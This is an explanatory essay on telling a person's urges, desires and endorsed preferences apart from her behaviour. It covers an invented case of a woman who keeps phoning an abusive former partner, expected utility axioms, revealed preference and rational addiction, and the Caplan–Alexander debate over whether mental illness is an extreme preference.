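# What a person really wants: telling urges, desires and endorsed preferences apart from behaviour

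## The question and the words for wanting

Desire, or wanting, is the state of mind that ordinarily moves a person to go after something, to look forward to having it and to mind being without it. Philosophers of mind argue about what sort of state it is, and moral philosophers about whether getting what one wants is what makes a life go well. Economists and decision theorists work with the related idea of preference, which is wanting one thing more than another. The things the word "want" covers usually occur together, so people rarely need to ask which of them is the wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She makes herself a cup, and if she can't, she feels an urge for one. She finds the thought of tea pleasant, her mind keeps returning to it, and tea seems to her a good idea.

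It is hard to tell what a person really wants when their urges, desires and endorsed preferences conflict. People do what they say they do not want to do, feel urges they reject, and regret what they freely chose. Some seek out pain, or say they have earned it. An observer has to decide which of these conflicting states to count as the person's preference.

### The telephone case

In an invented case, a woman phones a former partner several evenings a week, and he belittles her. She feels a strong pull to call him, which builds through the evening until she does. She gets no pleasure from the calls and regrets them the next day. When a friend asks why she puts up with it, she sometimes says she deserves to be treated this way. After watching this for months, the friend concludes that she secretly wants it.

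The friend has a point, since nobody makes the caller dial and she knows by now what she will hear. But "wants" could mean several different states, and "it" could mean several different things.

Schroeder (2006) writes in *Desire* that desires usually move people to act, give them urges, and incline them to joy when they get what they want and sorrow when they don't. The caller feels the urge and acts, but no joy follows, so it helps to have a separate word for each of these effects.

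A *behavioural desire* is a state that disposes a person to try to get something, whatever she feels about it. If any tendency to bring a thing about counted as wanting it, a woman with a tendency to stutter would want to stutter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The usual repair is to say that a person desires a thing if she is disposed to take whatever actions she believes are likely to bring it about. The caller passes this test because she finds his new number when he changes it, and she waits until he is home from work. She would fail it if her phone merely dialled him from her pocket every evening.

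*Attraction* is wanting something in the sense of finding it appealing and viewing the prospect of it with some pleasure. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes this from merely behavioural wanting. A weekend away with the friend attracts the caller, but she keeps cancelling it to stay near the phone. We aren't told whether the calls themselves attract her, and we can't infer it from her dialling.

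An *urge* is a felt pull towards an act. *Urges vs. Goals*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes urges as "concrete emotional pulls" and contrasts them with goals, which are what people tell themselves they are aiming at. An urge normally brings a behavioural desire with it, since the pull disposes the caller to dial even on the nights when she holds out. But she can also have a behavioural desire without an urge, as when she is disposed to renew her passport, and does so, without feeling any pull.

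*Liking* is pleasure in having the thing. It differs from attraction, which concerns the prospect of having it. The caller could find the thought of hearing his voice appealing every evening and take no pleasure in the call itself. Liking also differs from an urge. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) argues that repeated drug use can strengthen vulnerable people's urge to take a drug without making the drug more pleasant. A restatement from January 2026, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, adds that such urges, set off by cues or imagery, can persist for years after a person stops taking the drug. Nothing in the story shows that the caller is addicted, and evidence about drugs needs further argument before it applies to phone calls, but it does give a reason not to infer pleasure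 from the strength of an urge.

An *endorsed preference* is one that a person, on considering it, is content to have and to act on. Over breakfast the caller thinks about her wish to ring him and her wish to leave the phone alone, and she is content with the second. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as her wish for the pull to go away. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose best-known example, as a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare summarises it, is the unwilling addict. She wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and she wants the second desire to win. Frankfurt contrasted her with a "wanton" addict, who has the same two desires and no preference between them.

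Endorsed preferences and second-order desires often go together, but they are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many second-order desires are only means to something else. Its example is a man woken by a drunk in the street who wants not to act on his desire to yell, but only because he does not want rocks thrown at his window. Similarly, the caller might want to be rid of the pull only to stop her friend's nagging. That second-order desire would be little evidence of which life she is content to lead.

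A person has an *intrinsic desire* for what she wants at least partly for itself, and an *instrumental desire* for what she wants as a means to something else. If the caller rings to make the pull stop, or to get through an empty evening, her desire to ring is instrumental.

Most theorists treat a desire as a desire that some state of affairs should hold. Even "Nora wants tea" leaves open whether she wants to drink a cup soon or merely to own one, and the friend's "She wants it" leaves far more open. The caller may want to dial, to hear him answer, or for him to be kind for once. She may also, as the friend supposes, want him to belittle her. The first three could all be true even if she only puts up with the contempt. If she does want the contempt, she might not want it as a means to anything. Suppose she thinks she deserves to suffer and wants to get what she deserves. Being belittled would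 then itself be a case of getting what she deserves, and the encyclopedia calls her desire for it a "realizer" desire.

The last word is *regret*. *The use of crying over spilled milk* (Zeelenberg, 1999) defines it as the negative emotion a person feels on realising or imagining that her present situation would have been better had she acted differently. In economics, *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) defines it as the gap between what a player gets and what he believes he would have got by choosing otherwise. If the caller rates last night at 2 and believes that a night without the call would have been worth 5, her regret is 3. She never had that other night, so her belief about it may be wrong.

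### Three questions in one

Using these words, we can split "What does she really want?" into at least three questions: what she will do, what would be good for her, and, when she is in conflict with herself, which side other people should take, or at least respect.

What a person will do, what would be good for her and how others should respond to her request are different questions. Suppose that on Sunday afternoon the caller hands her phone to the friend and says not to give it back that night, whatever she says later. At ten o'clock she asks for it. If she gets it back, she will probably make the call. The call would probably be bad for her, since it brings no pleasure and a bad Monday. Neither prediction settles whether the friend should hand over the phone. An adult may ask for her own property back, even to do something that will hurt her, but she also asked for exactly this help a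 few hours earlier, with a clear head.

Economics has long been criticised for running these questions together. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality (2006)*, the economist Amartya Sen objected that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually chooses. A person with no use for the distinctions between these, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool." Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, identifies three uses of preference in economics, as the basis for theories of behaviour, of welfare and of rationality. The legal scholar Kreitner, in *Anti-preferences*, finds one gap between choices and preferences and another between preferences and welfare. He thinks satisfying preferences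 is a workable standard only where both gaps can be bridged. Otherwise he would treat the standard with extreme caution or drop it. In the telephone case, it is doubtful whether either gap can be bridged.

None of these lists quite matches the one above. Anderson's third job, rationality, concerns what it makes sense for the caller to do, whereas the friend holding the phone has to decide what to do about her. In all of them, though, answering one question does not yet answer the others. "She'll ring him, she always does" predicts her behaviour very well but is a poor guide to what is good for her. "She wants to be free of him" may be the right thing to honour on Sunday night, but anyone who used it to predict her behaviour would have been wrong several times a week for months.

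Mixing these senses of "want" can also do harm. If the former partner says that she must want to be spoken to like that, since she keeps ringing, he is using her behaviour to justify his own.

A theory of desire faces the same choice of purpose. *Theorizing about Desire (2008)*, a post on the same blog, discusses whether such a theory should match everyday judgement, predict behaviour, or pick out the desires whose fulfilment is good for a person. It suggests that these aims might lead a theorist to focus on feeling, drive and evaluation respectively. For example, someone who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it plainly desires to eat it in everyday terms, but that desire is no guide to what would be good for him.

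Sometimes "really" means "most", and the friend is asking which of the caller's desires is strongest. The answer depends on how strength is measured. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the stronger of two desires is the one a person is disposed to act on when she believes she can satisfy either but not both, other things being equal. By that measure, the desire to ring usually wins. If strength is how much a prospect appeals, the weekend away may win. Burdman (2025) argues that desires vary in strength along several dimensions, none of them privileged, and highlights how long a desire persists and how often it comes back. The desire to ring returns most evenings and is gone by morning, while the wish to be done with him may be weaker at ten at night but lasts all week.

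### What "secretly" adds

The friend's word "secretly" implies that the caller either hides her wish or does not know she has it. If she hides it, perhaps out of shame, she is misleading her friend, and the friend needs some reason to think that her account of herself is dishonest. If she does not know she has it, she may be sincere and still mistaken about what she wants.

People can be wrong about what they want for ordinary reasons. In *How do we know our own desires?*, Katja Grace (2016) describes longing for something without knowing what. She considers a glass of water, sees whether it appeals, and then tries the next idea. If much self-knowledge works like this, she reasons, people are probably wrong about their desires fairly often. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, argues for a similar view in more detail. In her example, Katherine hears the words "have another" in her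 head while watching her son sleep, and does not know whether she wants a second child. She notices that she lingers over the memory of a newborn, and that she feels something that could be envy when an acquaintance reveals that she is pregnant. She then tries saying "I want another child" to see whether it sticks. On Lawlor's account, Katherine is inferring the causes of her own thoughts and feelings, and such an inference can be wrong.

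Lawlor reserves the term "unconscious" for desires that systematic barriers keep out of a person's awareness. In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus describes a man who dodges his girlfriend's calls because he knows she means to leave him. This could be the telephone case from the other person's side. The man represses what he knows and sincerely explains that he just gets an urge to go running at those hours. Marcus contrasts this repression with plain ignorance, as when a hungry woman has no idea what she feels like eating but her roommate, who has seen what pleases her, does.

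So a person can want something while sincerely denying it, and there is experimental evidence for something like this. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for an infusion of cocaine and another for salt water. On a day when the dose was too low to produce any feeling of pleasure or measurable effect on the heart, the users said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they were trying the two equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge take this to be wanting without conscious desire. The study supports that conclusion, but the want it found is a disposition to press a button, with no sign that the users found the infusions appealing.

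The caller openly talks about her pull to ring. The friend claims to have uncovered a further wish, to be belittled, but the calls alone are weak evidence for that because the pull she admits to already explains them. The caller's remark that she deserves the treatment is better evidence, though a person can think she deserves something without wanting it.

### Five answers

Suppose a woman keeps phoning someone, though over breakfast she thinks it best to leave the phone alone. Philosophers and economists have defended five broad views of what she really wants. On the first, her actions show it, so if she keeps ringing when she could stop, she wants to ring. On the second, really wanting something means being attracted to it, so her urge to call counts only if something about the call appeals to her. On the third, she really wants what she endorses, which is to leave the phone alone. On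 the fourth, she really wants what she would want, or want for herself, if she were well informed and thinking clearly. On the fifth, she has no single true preference, only several states that matter for different purposes.

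## What a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function records

People who hold that actions show what a person really wants often borrow the word "preference" from decision theory, which studies how someone's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together. The word has an exact meaning there. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, an observer can represent them with numbers, called utilities. These numbers record only how she ranks gambles, not how much she wants each thing.

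### The four axioms

The theorem concerns outcomes and lotteries. A lottery is a gamble that yields various outcomes with known probabilities. Capital letters stand for outcomes or lotteries. A ≽ B means a person ranks A at least as high as B, A ≻ B means she ranks A strictly higher, and A ~ B means she ranks them equally. pA + (1 − p)B is a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Decision theorists call the four conditions axioms.

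*Completeness* means that for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so she can compare any two options, even if she ranks them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether she must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The usual defence is that a person who breaks this rule can lose money for nothing. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Holding a cup of tea, she will pay a penny to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to get her tea back.

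*Continuity* is the condition that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. People who object that no risk of death, however small, is worth taking for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death.

*Independence* means that, for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. If she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and hot water to a coin toss between coffee and hot water. The chance of hot water is the same in both gambles, so it should make no difference.

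### From a ranking to numbers

Nora wants tea. She ranks it above coffee, and coffee above plain hot water. We offer her a choice between a coffee for certain and a lottery that yields tea with probability p and hot water otherwise. At p = 0.95 she takes the lottery, and at p = 0.3 she takes the coffee. By continuity, she is indifferent at some point in between, say p = 0.7. If we give tea the number 1 and hot water 0, coffee gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

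We can work out her ranking of every other gamble on these drinks from that one answer. For example, she might have to choose between a 90% chance of coffee and a 65% chance of tea, with hot water if she loses. A coffee is as good to her as a 70% chance of tea, so by independence we can substitute one for the other. A 90% chance of coffee is then as good as a 63% chance of tea (0.9 × 0.7), so she should choose the 65% chance of tea.

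The general proof works the same way. It replaces each outcome in a lottery with a chance of the best outcome, chosen so that the person ranks the two equally. This reduces the whole lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and she prefers whichever lottery gives her the higher chance. The proof assumes that she cares only about overall probabilities, not about whether one draw or several decide the result.

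Stated in full, the theorem is that a person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

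The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Any other function u′ that represents the same ranking in this way has the form u′ = au + b, where a > 0.

With a = 10 and b = 20, Nora's drinks score 30, 27 and 20 instead of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the new numbers represent her preferences just as well. On both scales, the gap between hot water and coffee is 7/3 times the gap between coffee and tea. But tea's score is about 1.43 times coffee's on the first scale and 1.11 times on the second, so it makes no sense to ask how many times better tea is than coffee. Dietrich and List (2016) note in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that most economists would regard the claim that one utility is twice another as meaningless.

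Nora's ranking comes first, and the numbers describe it. She doesn't have to calculate anything, and utility is not an additional thing she wants.

### How preference differs from wanting

The woman in the telephone case wants to go away for the weekend with her friend, and she also wants to stay near the phone. She can't do both, but wanting both isn't inconsistent. Strictly preferring each option to the other would be inconsistent, because A ≻ B rules out B ≽ A.

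A preference in this sense compares options with everything taken into account. If she ranks staying by the phone above the weekend, the ranking doesn't show how much the weekend appeals to her. A preference also doesn't require desire, since a dental patient may prefer a filling to an extraction and want neither. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of attempts to build AI systems that satisfy people's preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, and that a utility function leaves out the content of those values.

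The numbers don't measure the strength of a feeling either. The caller's urge to ring at ten at night may be the strongest feeling she has all week. Yet if the hospital rang about her mother, she would go at once, perhaps without feeling any urge at all. Her mother's safety would have a much higher utility than making the call.

Even for money, the numbers combine how much a person values each amount with how they feel about risk. Suppose two people are each indifferent between £50 for certain and a 70% chance of £100. If £0 scores 0 and £100 scores 1, then £50 scores 0.7 for both of them. Yet one would hardly notice the second £50, while the other values every pound equally but hates taking chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several theorists fault standard decision theory for failing to distinguish attitudes to risk from attitudes to amounts.

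Since b can be any number, a utility function also doesn't mark the point where good outcomes end and bad ones begin. Nora's 1, 0.7 and 0 would fit someone who loves all three drinks or someone who finds all three disgusting. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, a paper on well-being, describes a spirit who offers a person clear skies for a fee. Delight at the thought of sunshine and dread of clouds would each make the person willing to pay more, so the fee alone doesn't show which one they feel.

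The friend suspects that the caller secretly wants to be belittled. Suppose that at ten o'clock the caller assigns a utility of 1 to a call in which he is kind, 0.6 to a call in which he belittles her, and 0 to a night alone with the pull. The 0.6 doesn't show that she sees being belittled as good. Subtracting 1 from each number gives 0, −0.4 and −1, which represent the same preferences but make the belittling call look like the lesser of two evils. Another woman, who finds the man's insults funny and is merely bored on other evenings, could have the same utilities.

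A person can also meet all four axioms while acting on a compulsion. Suppose a man washes his hands forty times a day. He would accept a 20% risk of losing his job rather than leave the basin, but not a 60% risk, and he is indifferent at 40%. If washing and keeping the job scores 1 and losing the job scores 0, then leaving the basin and keeping the job scores 0.6. His other choices are just as consistent, so he breaks no axiom. Yet he may know that his hands are clean, get no pleasure from washing and wish he could stop.

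Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that on one reading the theory covers any consistent chooser, whatever its psychology, and that researchers have applied it fruitfully to rats and pigeons. On that reading, the hand-washer's utility function shows that his choices form a pattern, but it is no evidence that washing attracts him or that he endorses it.

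### Two readings of "prefers"

Economists have traditionally favoured a *behavioural* reading, on which preferring A to B just means that one chooses A over B, or would do so. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes this as the view that there is no gap between what a person chooses and what they prefer. Most philosophers favour a *mental* reading, on which a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause and explain the choice. Thoma describes Daniel Hausman's version as the view that a person prefers A to B when they evaluate A as better, taking into account everything they consider relevant.

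On the behavioural reading, the hand-washer prefers to wash, whereas on Hausman's reading his preference depends on his judgement. If he judges that, all things considered, it would be better to walk away from the basin, then he prefers to walk away and is acting against his preference by washing. The two readings also differ over completeness. Completeness is almost automatic if preferring is choosing, because a person faced with two options has to end up with one of them, but it may fail if preferring is judging, because a person may never have formed a judgement about many pairs of options.

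Dietrich and List defend the mental reading for economics as a science against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory and that such a theory has no content beyond its implications for choice. Dietrich and List reply that the second claim would not follow even if the first were true. Archaeologists have little evidence except pots and other remains, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists detect electrons by their traces and still take electrons to be real. The kinds of evidence could also change, since what people say or what happens in their bodies could bear on a theory of choice. If that is right, an observer of the telephone case may consider what the caller says over breakfast as well as what she does at ten.

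Thoma defends the behavioural reading without doubting that minds exist. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning. The next morning she drinks tea because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. If the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", her ranking has flipped overnight. To find one steady ranking, an observer has to describe the outcomes in much more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting and perhaps whether she is using up the last tea bag. But when she reaches for the coffee half asleep, she is moved by liking its taste, and she probably has no attitude towards outcomes described in such detail. Thoma therefore argues that the mental reading credits people with states of mind they often don't have.

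She adds that a ranking of such detailed packages does little to explain a choice. When a child swaps one trading card for another, we conclude that she preferred the new card with all its features, but we don't know, of any one feature, whether she chose the card "because of it, or in spite of it." Similarly, on most nights the caller ranks a package that includes his contempt above a quiet evening. Her friend wants to know whether she calls because of the contempt or in spite of it, and the ranking doesn't show which.

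It might help to compare her choices across many evenings. If she stopped ringing whenever he was in a good mood, the friend's theory would be much more plausible. Thoma thinks the behavioural reading can assist ordinary explanation in this way. In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), she recommends describing the options finely enough to capture the pattern in someone's choices, and only then asking which states of mind best explain it. Such inference has limits. A proof by Armstrong and Mindermann, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, suggests that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a person who pursues her preferences from one who acts against them.

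The behavioural reading still has to take account of what the chooser believes. If Nora takes coffee because she wrongly believes that the tea has run out, her choice doesn't show that she prefers coffee. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that an economist has to describe the options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs, but argues that preference itself can still be understood in terms of choice.

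The right reading may depend on what the theory is used for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mental reading is better for describing people, but that anyone who uses the theory to say how people ought to choose needs the behavioural one. In the telephone case, the caller's conduct is excellent evidence of her preference on the behavioural reading, but she may neither find that preference appealing nor approve of it. On Hausman's reading, her preference is closer to what she endorses, but her conduct may not show it. An observer most needs an argument when moving from a preference inferred from her behaviour on the first reading to her considered judgement on the second.

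### Choices that depend on the menu

Amartya Sen argues that there is more to preference than choice. A guest at a dinner party is offered the fruit basket when one apple is left. She would like it, but it is rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. If preferring is choosing, then she prefers taking nothing to taking an apple when the basket holds one apple, but has the opposite preference when it holds two. No single ranking of "apple" and "nothing" yields both choices, though her behaviour is sensible. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without considering what the person is trying to do.

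The standard fix is to redescribe the outcomes. If "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" count as different outcomes, the guest can rank "taking nothing" between them, and her choices fit one ranking. Thoma's coffee and tea example needs the same fix.

Regret is another common candidate. In a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais posed in the 1950s, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many take the chance of $2,500. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. One explanation is that winning nothing hurts more when you have turned down a certain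 $2,400. If "nothing, with regret" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing", the contradiction disappears.

The caller's choices can look inconsistent in a similar way. With nothing else on offer, she calls him rather than sit at home. When a friend has invited her to dinner and she is too tired to go, she sits at home without calling him, because she would hate to have passed up the dinner for a call. Her choices are consistent if we count "calling" and "calling and regretting it" as two outcomes. She ranks calling first, sitting at home second, and calling and regretting it last.

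The philosopher John Broome accepts this kind of redescription but saw that, without limits, it would stop the axioms from ruling anything out. The woman in the earlier example prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. We could describe her options as "tea when the alternative was coffee", "tea when the alternative was cocoa", and so on. That makes six outcomes, each of which appears in only one comparison, so her preferences can no longer form a circle. She still loses her three pence, but she now satisfies transitivity. Any behaviour at all would fit some ranking in this way, so the caller's friend would learn nothing from the fact that the caller's behaviour fits one.

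Broome responds by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in regret plausibly passes this test, but the difference between tea and "tea when the alternative was cocoa" does not. The drawback is that someone has to judge which differences qualify, and choices alone can't settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more relaxed response, which is to treat the axioms as a way of organising what we know about someone's beliefs and desires, rather than as a test that people can fail. That seems reasonable for an economist fitting a model, but it means giving up any claim that having a utility function is an achievement.

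### Conflict over time and between levels

The caller can be in conflict with herself without breaking the axioms, because they apply to one ranking at one moment. On Sunday afternoon she ranks a night without the call above a night with it, at ten o'clock she ranks them the other way round, and on Monday she is back to her first view. Each of these three rankings can be complete and transitive and meet the theorem's other requirements.

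Her changes of mind can still cost her money. Suppose she pays £5 on Sunday afternoon for a box with a time lock, shuts her phone in it, and at ten that night pays a neighbour £5 to break it open. She has her phone back but is £10 poorer, like the woman who paid three pence to get her own tea back. The tea-drinker lost money because her single ranking contained a circle, whereas the caller lost money because she held two different rankings six hours apart. Anyone who thinks the caller irrational needs a further principle about how a person's preferences at different times should fit together.

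A conflict between levels of desire doesn't have to break an axiom either, because outcomes can include a person's own desires. At ten o'clock there are three possibilities: she feels no pull and doesn't ring, she feels the pull and rings, or she feels the pull and holds out. She may rank them in that order, with utilities of, say, 1, 0.5 and 0. This ranking contains both her wish to be rid of the pull and her choice to give in to it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could have a ranking of the same form, but so could someone who finds the pull tiring and has no objection to the calls, so the ranking does not show which life she endorses.

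On the remaining night, she thinks, with the phone in her hand, that it would be better not to ring, but she rings anyway. On the behavioural reading she prefers to ring, and on Hausman's she prefers not to. Her judgement conflicts with her act, and none of the four axioms concerns how the two are related.

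## The view that actions show what a person really wants

On most evenings the caller rings the man who belittles her, and over breakfast she says she wants to stop. Someone who judges by actions gives little weight to what she says. She could leave the phone alone but she rings him, so on this view she must want to ring him more than she wants to stop. The economist Murray Rothbard called this idea "demonstrated preference" in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*. If a man spends an hour at a concert rather than at a film, we can deduce that he preferred the concert. If he spends five dollars on a shirt, he preferred the shirt to anything else he could have bought with the money.

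A decision theorist can use "prefers" to mean "chooses" without claiming anything about a person's inner life. People who tell someone "you must want it" because of what she does are making a stronger claim. They think her choices show what she really wants, and that when she denies it she is either mistaken or not being honest with them.

### Why trust actions over words

People can say they want something without giving anything up for it. A drinker who tells his wife he wants to stop loses nothing by saying so and may win some patience, but every evening without a drink means giving up something he values. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this point about alcoholics in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006). He writes that few of them will admit that they put drink ahead of family and career, and that expressing regret is an excellent way to avoid being punished for it.

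In a later blog post, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan suggests that heavy drinkers say "I have a disease" so casually that it doesn't feel to them like deception. He compares this to turning down an invitation. People usually say "I can't come to your party" when they simply don't want to go, because they want to avoid an ugly remark and nobody checks the wording.

Judging what people want by their actions is also meant to protect them from observers who think they know better. In 1973 American psychiatrists voted to remove homosexuality from their list of mental illnesses. Caplan points out that no new medical finding prompted the vote, and concludes that the original diagnosis was a moral judgement. Psychiatrists also twice hospitalised the economist Deirdre McCloskey against her will because they could not understand why she wanted to live as a woman. If observers may overrule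 what someone does by appealing to what she "really" wants, they will often substitute their own tastes for hers.

That is a serious worry, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Caplan needs. McCloskey's words and actions agreed, and the psychiatrists overrode both. Her case is a good reason to believe people about themselves, but it doesn't help us with the caller, whose words and actions conflict, so the friend has to disbelieve one of them.

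### From Samuelson to rational addiction

The chapter *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* lays out economists' simplest model of choice, in which people rank their options and take the highest-ranked one their constraints allow. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed, in effect, working backwards from people's choices to their rankings. If we know which options a person could have had, the one she took shows us which of them she ranked highest, so we don't need to ask her or measure her feelings. This approach later became known as revealed preference.

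Samuelson's main condition is that if someone takes one thing when she could have had another, she must not take the second when she could have had the first. Suppose tea costs £2 and cake £1, and Nora spends £10 on four teas and two cakes. She could have had two teas and five cakes for £9, so she has revealed a preference for the basket she bought. The next week she has £12 and buys two teas and five cakes at new prices. If tea now costs £3 and cake £1, last week's basket would cost £14, which she can't afford, so her choices are consistent. If tea instead costs £1 and cake £2, she has spent £12 when last week's basket would have cost £8, so no single ranking of the baskets fits both weeks.

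Even if a person's choices fit a ranking, we can infer that the ranking reflects what she wants only if we assume that nothing but the ranking and her constraints affected what she did.

Addiction looks like a clear case where that assumption fails. In "A Theory of Rational Addiction" (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that it needn't. In a simplified version of their model, S is the stock of past use that a smoker carries into each period, c is what she smokes in that period, and d is the share of the stock that wears off:

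next period's S = (1 − d) × S + c

If half the stock wears off each period and she smokes 10 cigarettes per period, S settles at 20. A high stock harms her but also makes the next cigarette worth more to her than to a non-smoker. Becker and Murphy assume that she foresees all this and chooses the best path of smoking for her over time, giving later periods somewhat less weight. Each cigarette can then be the best choice for someone with her stock, even if she would be better off with a stock of zero.

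The model makes the testable prediction that a smoker who learns that the price will rise next year will cut down now, because a stronger habit will be more expensive to keep up. The model is also consistent with a smoker sincerely wishing she had never started while she lights another cigarette. So neither escalating use nor regret proves that an addict is acting against her preferences.

The view has more trouble explaining people who pay to restrict themselves. Someone following her best plan gains nothing by locking her cigarettes away, since she already intends to smoke the right number. Yet the caller hands over her phone on Sunday afternoon. Caplan is unimpressed by theories that explain this by splitting a person into competing selves. If such theories mattered much in practice, he writes, stickK.com, a website where people sign contracts to keep their resolutions, would be a technology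 giant. Low demand for such contracts suggests that few people want to restrict themselves badly enough to pay, or that few think it would work, but it doesn't explain the people who do pay.

### Caplan's test

Caplan's 2006 article extends the economists' model to mental illness, building on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's view that mental illness is a myth and that a diagnosis is really a moral judgement. Caplan first models bodily disease as a tighter constraint. Someone with the flu might walk at two miles an hour instead of four, so eight miles take four hours instead of two and leave less time for rest. Whatever he prefers, he can no longer choose some combinations of walking and resting that were possible when he was well.

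Caplan argues that most mental disorders change what people want to do without changing what they can do. He calls the resulting wants *extreme preferences*. Few people share or condone them, and they have large effects on a person's life, but they still satisfy the axioms of choice theory. On his account, alcoholism is an unusually strong taste for alcohol compared with other goods, and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a strong dislike of work combined with a strong taste for variety. He also remarks that *homo economicus*, the selfish agent of economics textbooks, arguably has antisocial personality disorder by definition.

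For doubtful cases Caplan proposes the "gun-to-the-head test", which is to consider whether a change in incentives alone would change the behaviour. If an alcoholic stops drinking when someone points a gun at him, then he was able to be sober all along and preferred not to be. Pointing a gun at a paralysed man won't make him walk. Caplan notes one exception in a footnote, which is that a person might refuse to change his behaviour whatever the incentive, and so choose death even though he could have done otherwise.

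Few people are threatened with a gun, so Caplan turns to milder incentives. He cites a study of opium use in the Dutch East Indies between 1923 and 1938 as evidence that demand for hard drugs is "quite sensitive to price". He also cites research on contingency management, which offers heavy users rewards for staying sober, and reports that a high percentage of them will stop abruptly "for a moderate price". He gives no numerical estimate for either finding.

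His evidence from psychiatric hospitals is more detailed. In "token economies", staff give patients tokens for desired behaviour, which they can exchange for snacks, magazines or passes to walk in the grounds. This improves hygiene and reduces violence, and can also reduce screaming, rituals and delusional talk. Patients respond to threats too. In one small study of women who had received electric shock treatment, three out of ten dreaded it for years and hid their anger at their husbands for fear of being sent back.

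This evidence shows that many people with a diagnosis can act differently if it is worth their while, and anyone who says they have no control at all must explain that. But the women in the shock study presumably stayed angry. Their behaviour changed as soon as expressing anger became dangerous, and it then became a worse guide to what they felt. So a behaviour's response to incentives doesn't show that the person has no feeling pushing her towards it.

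Caplan thinks that in some cases the belief itself responds to incentives. The mathematician John Nash, who had a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, believed at times that he was a godlike figure. He gave up these ideas after long stays in hospital and later compared his recovery to using willpower to diet. Caplan argues that if Nash had been unable to see himself as anything but a god, he would have expected to walk free whenever he liked and would have had no reason to impress psychiatrists.

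### Itches, coughs and migraines

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He compares Alice, who has depression and ADHD, with Bob, an executive who has the flu. Alice often calls in sick, can't concentrate and spends her evenings in bed. Bob normally works 14-hour days and trains for the Boston Marathon, but this week he too misses work, can't concentrate and lies in bed. Caplan would say that Alice has unusual preferences and Bob has a constraint, though they behave the same way this week.

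Caplan answers that having the flu reduces both his desire to lift weights and the most he can lift, while being sick of a job reduces only a person's desire to work.

In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), Alexander replies that nobody who complains of the flu is complaining about how much they can lift. He then argues that Caplan's test gives absurd results for some illnesses. He once had a form of shingles that causes intense itching with no visible rash. He would have stopped scratching if someone had threatened to shoot him for it, so by Caplan's test he had merely acquired a preference for scratching. A person with a chest infection might suppress a cough at gunpoint. A person with a migraine lies in the dark, but she would go to a party if her life depended on it, so by the same test her migraine is a preference for lying in the dark.

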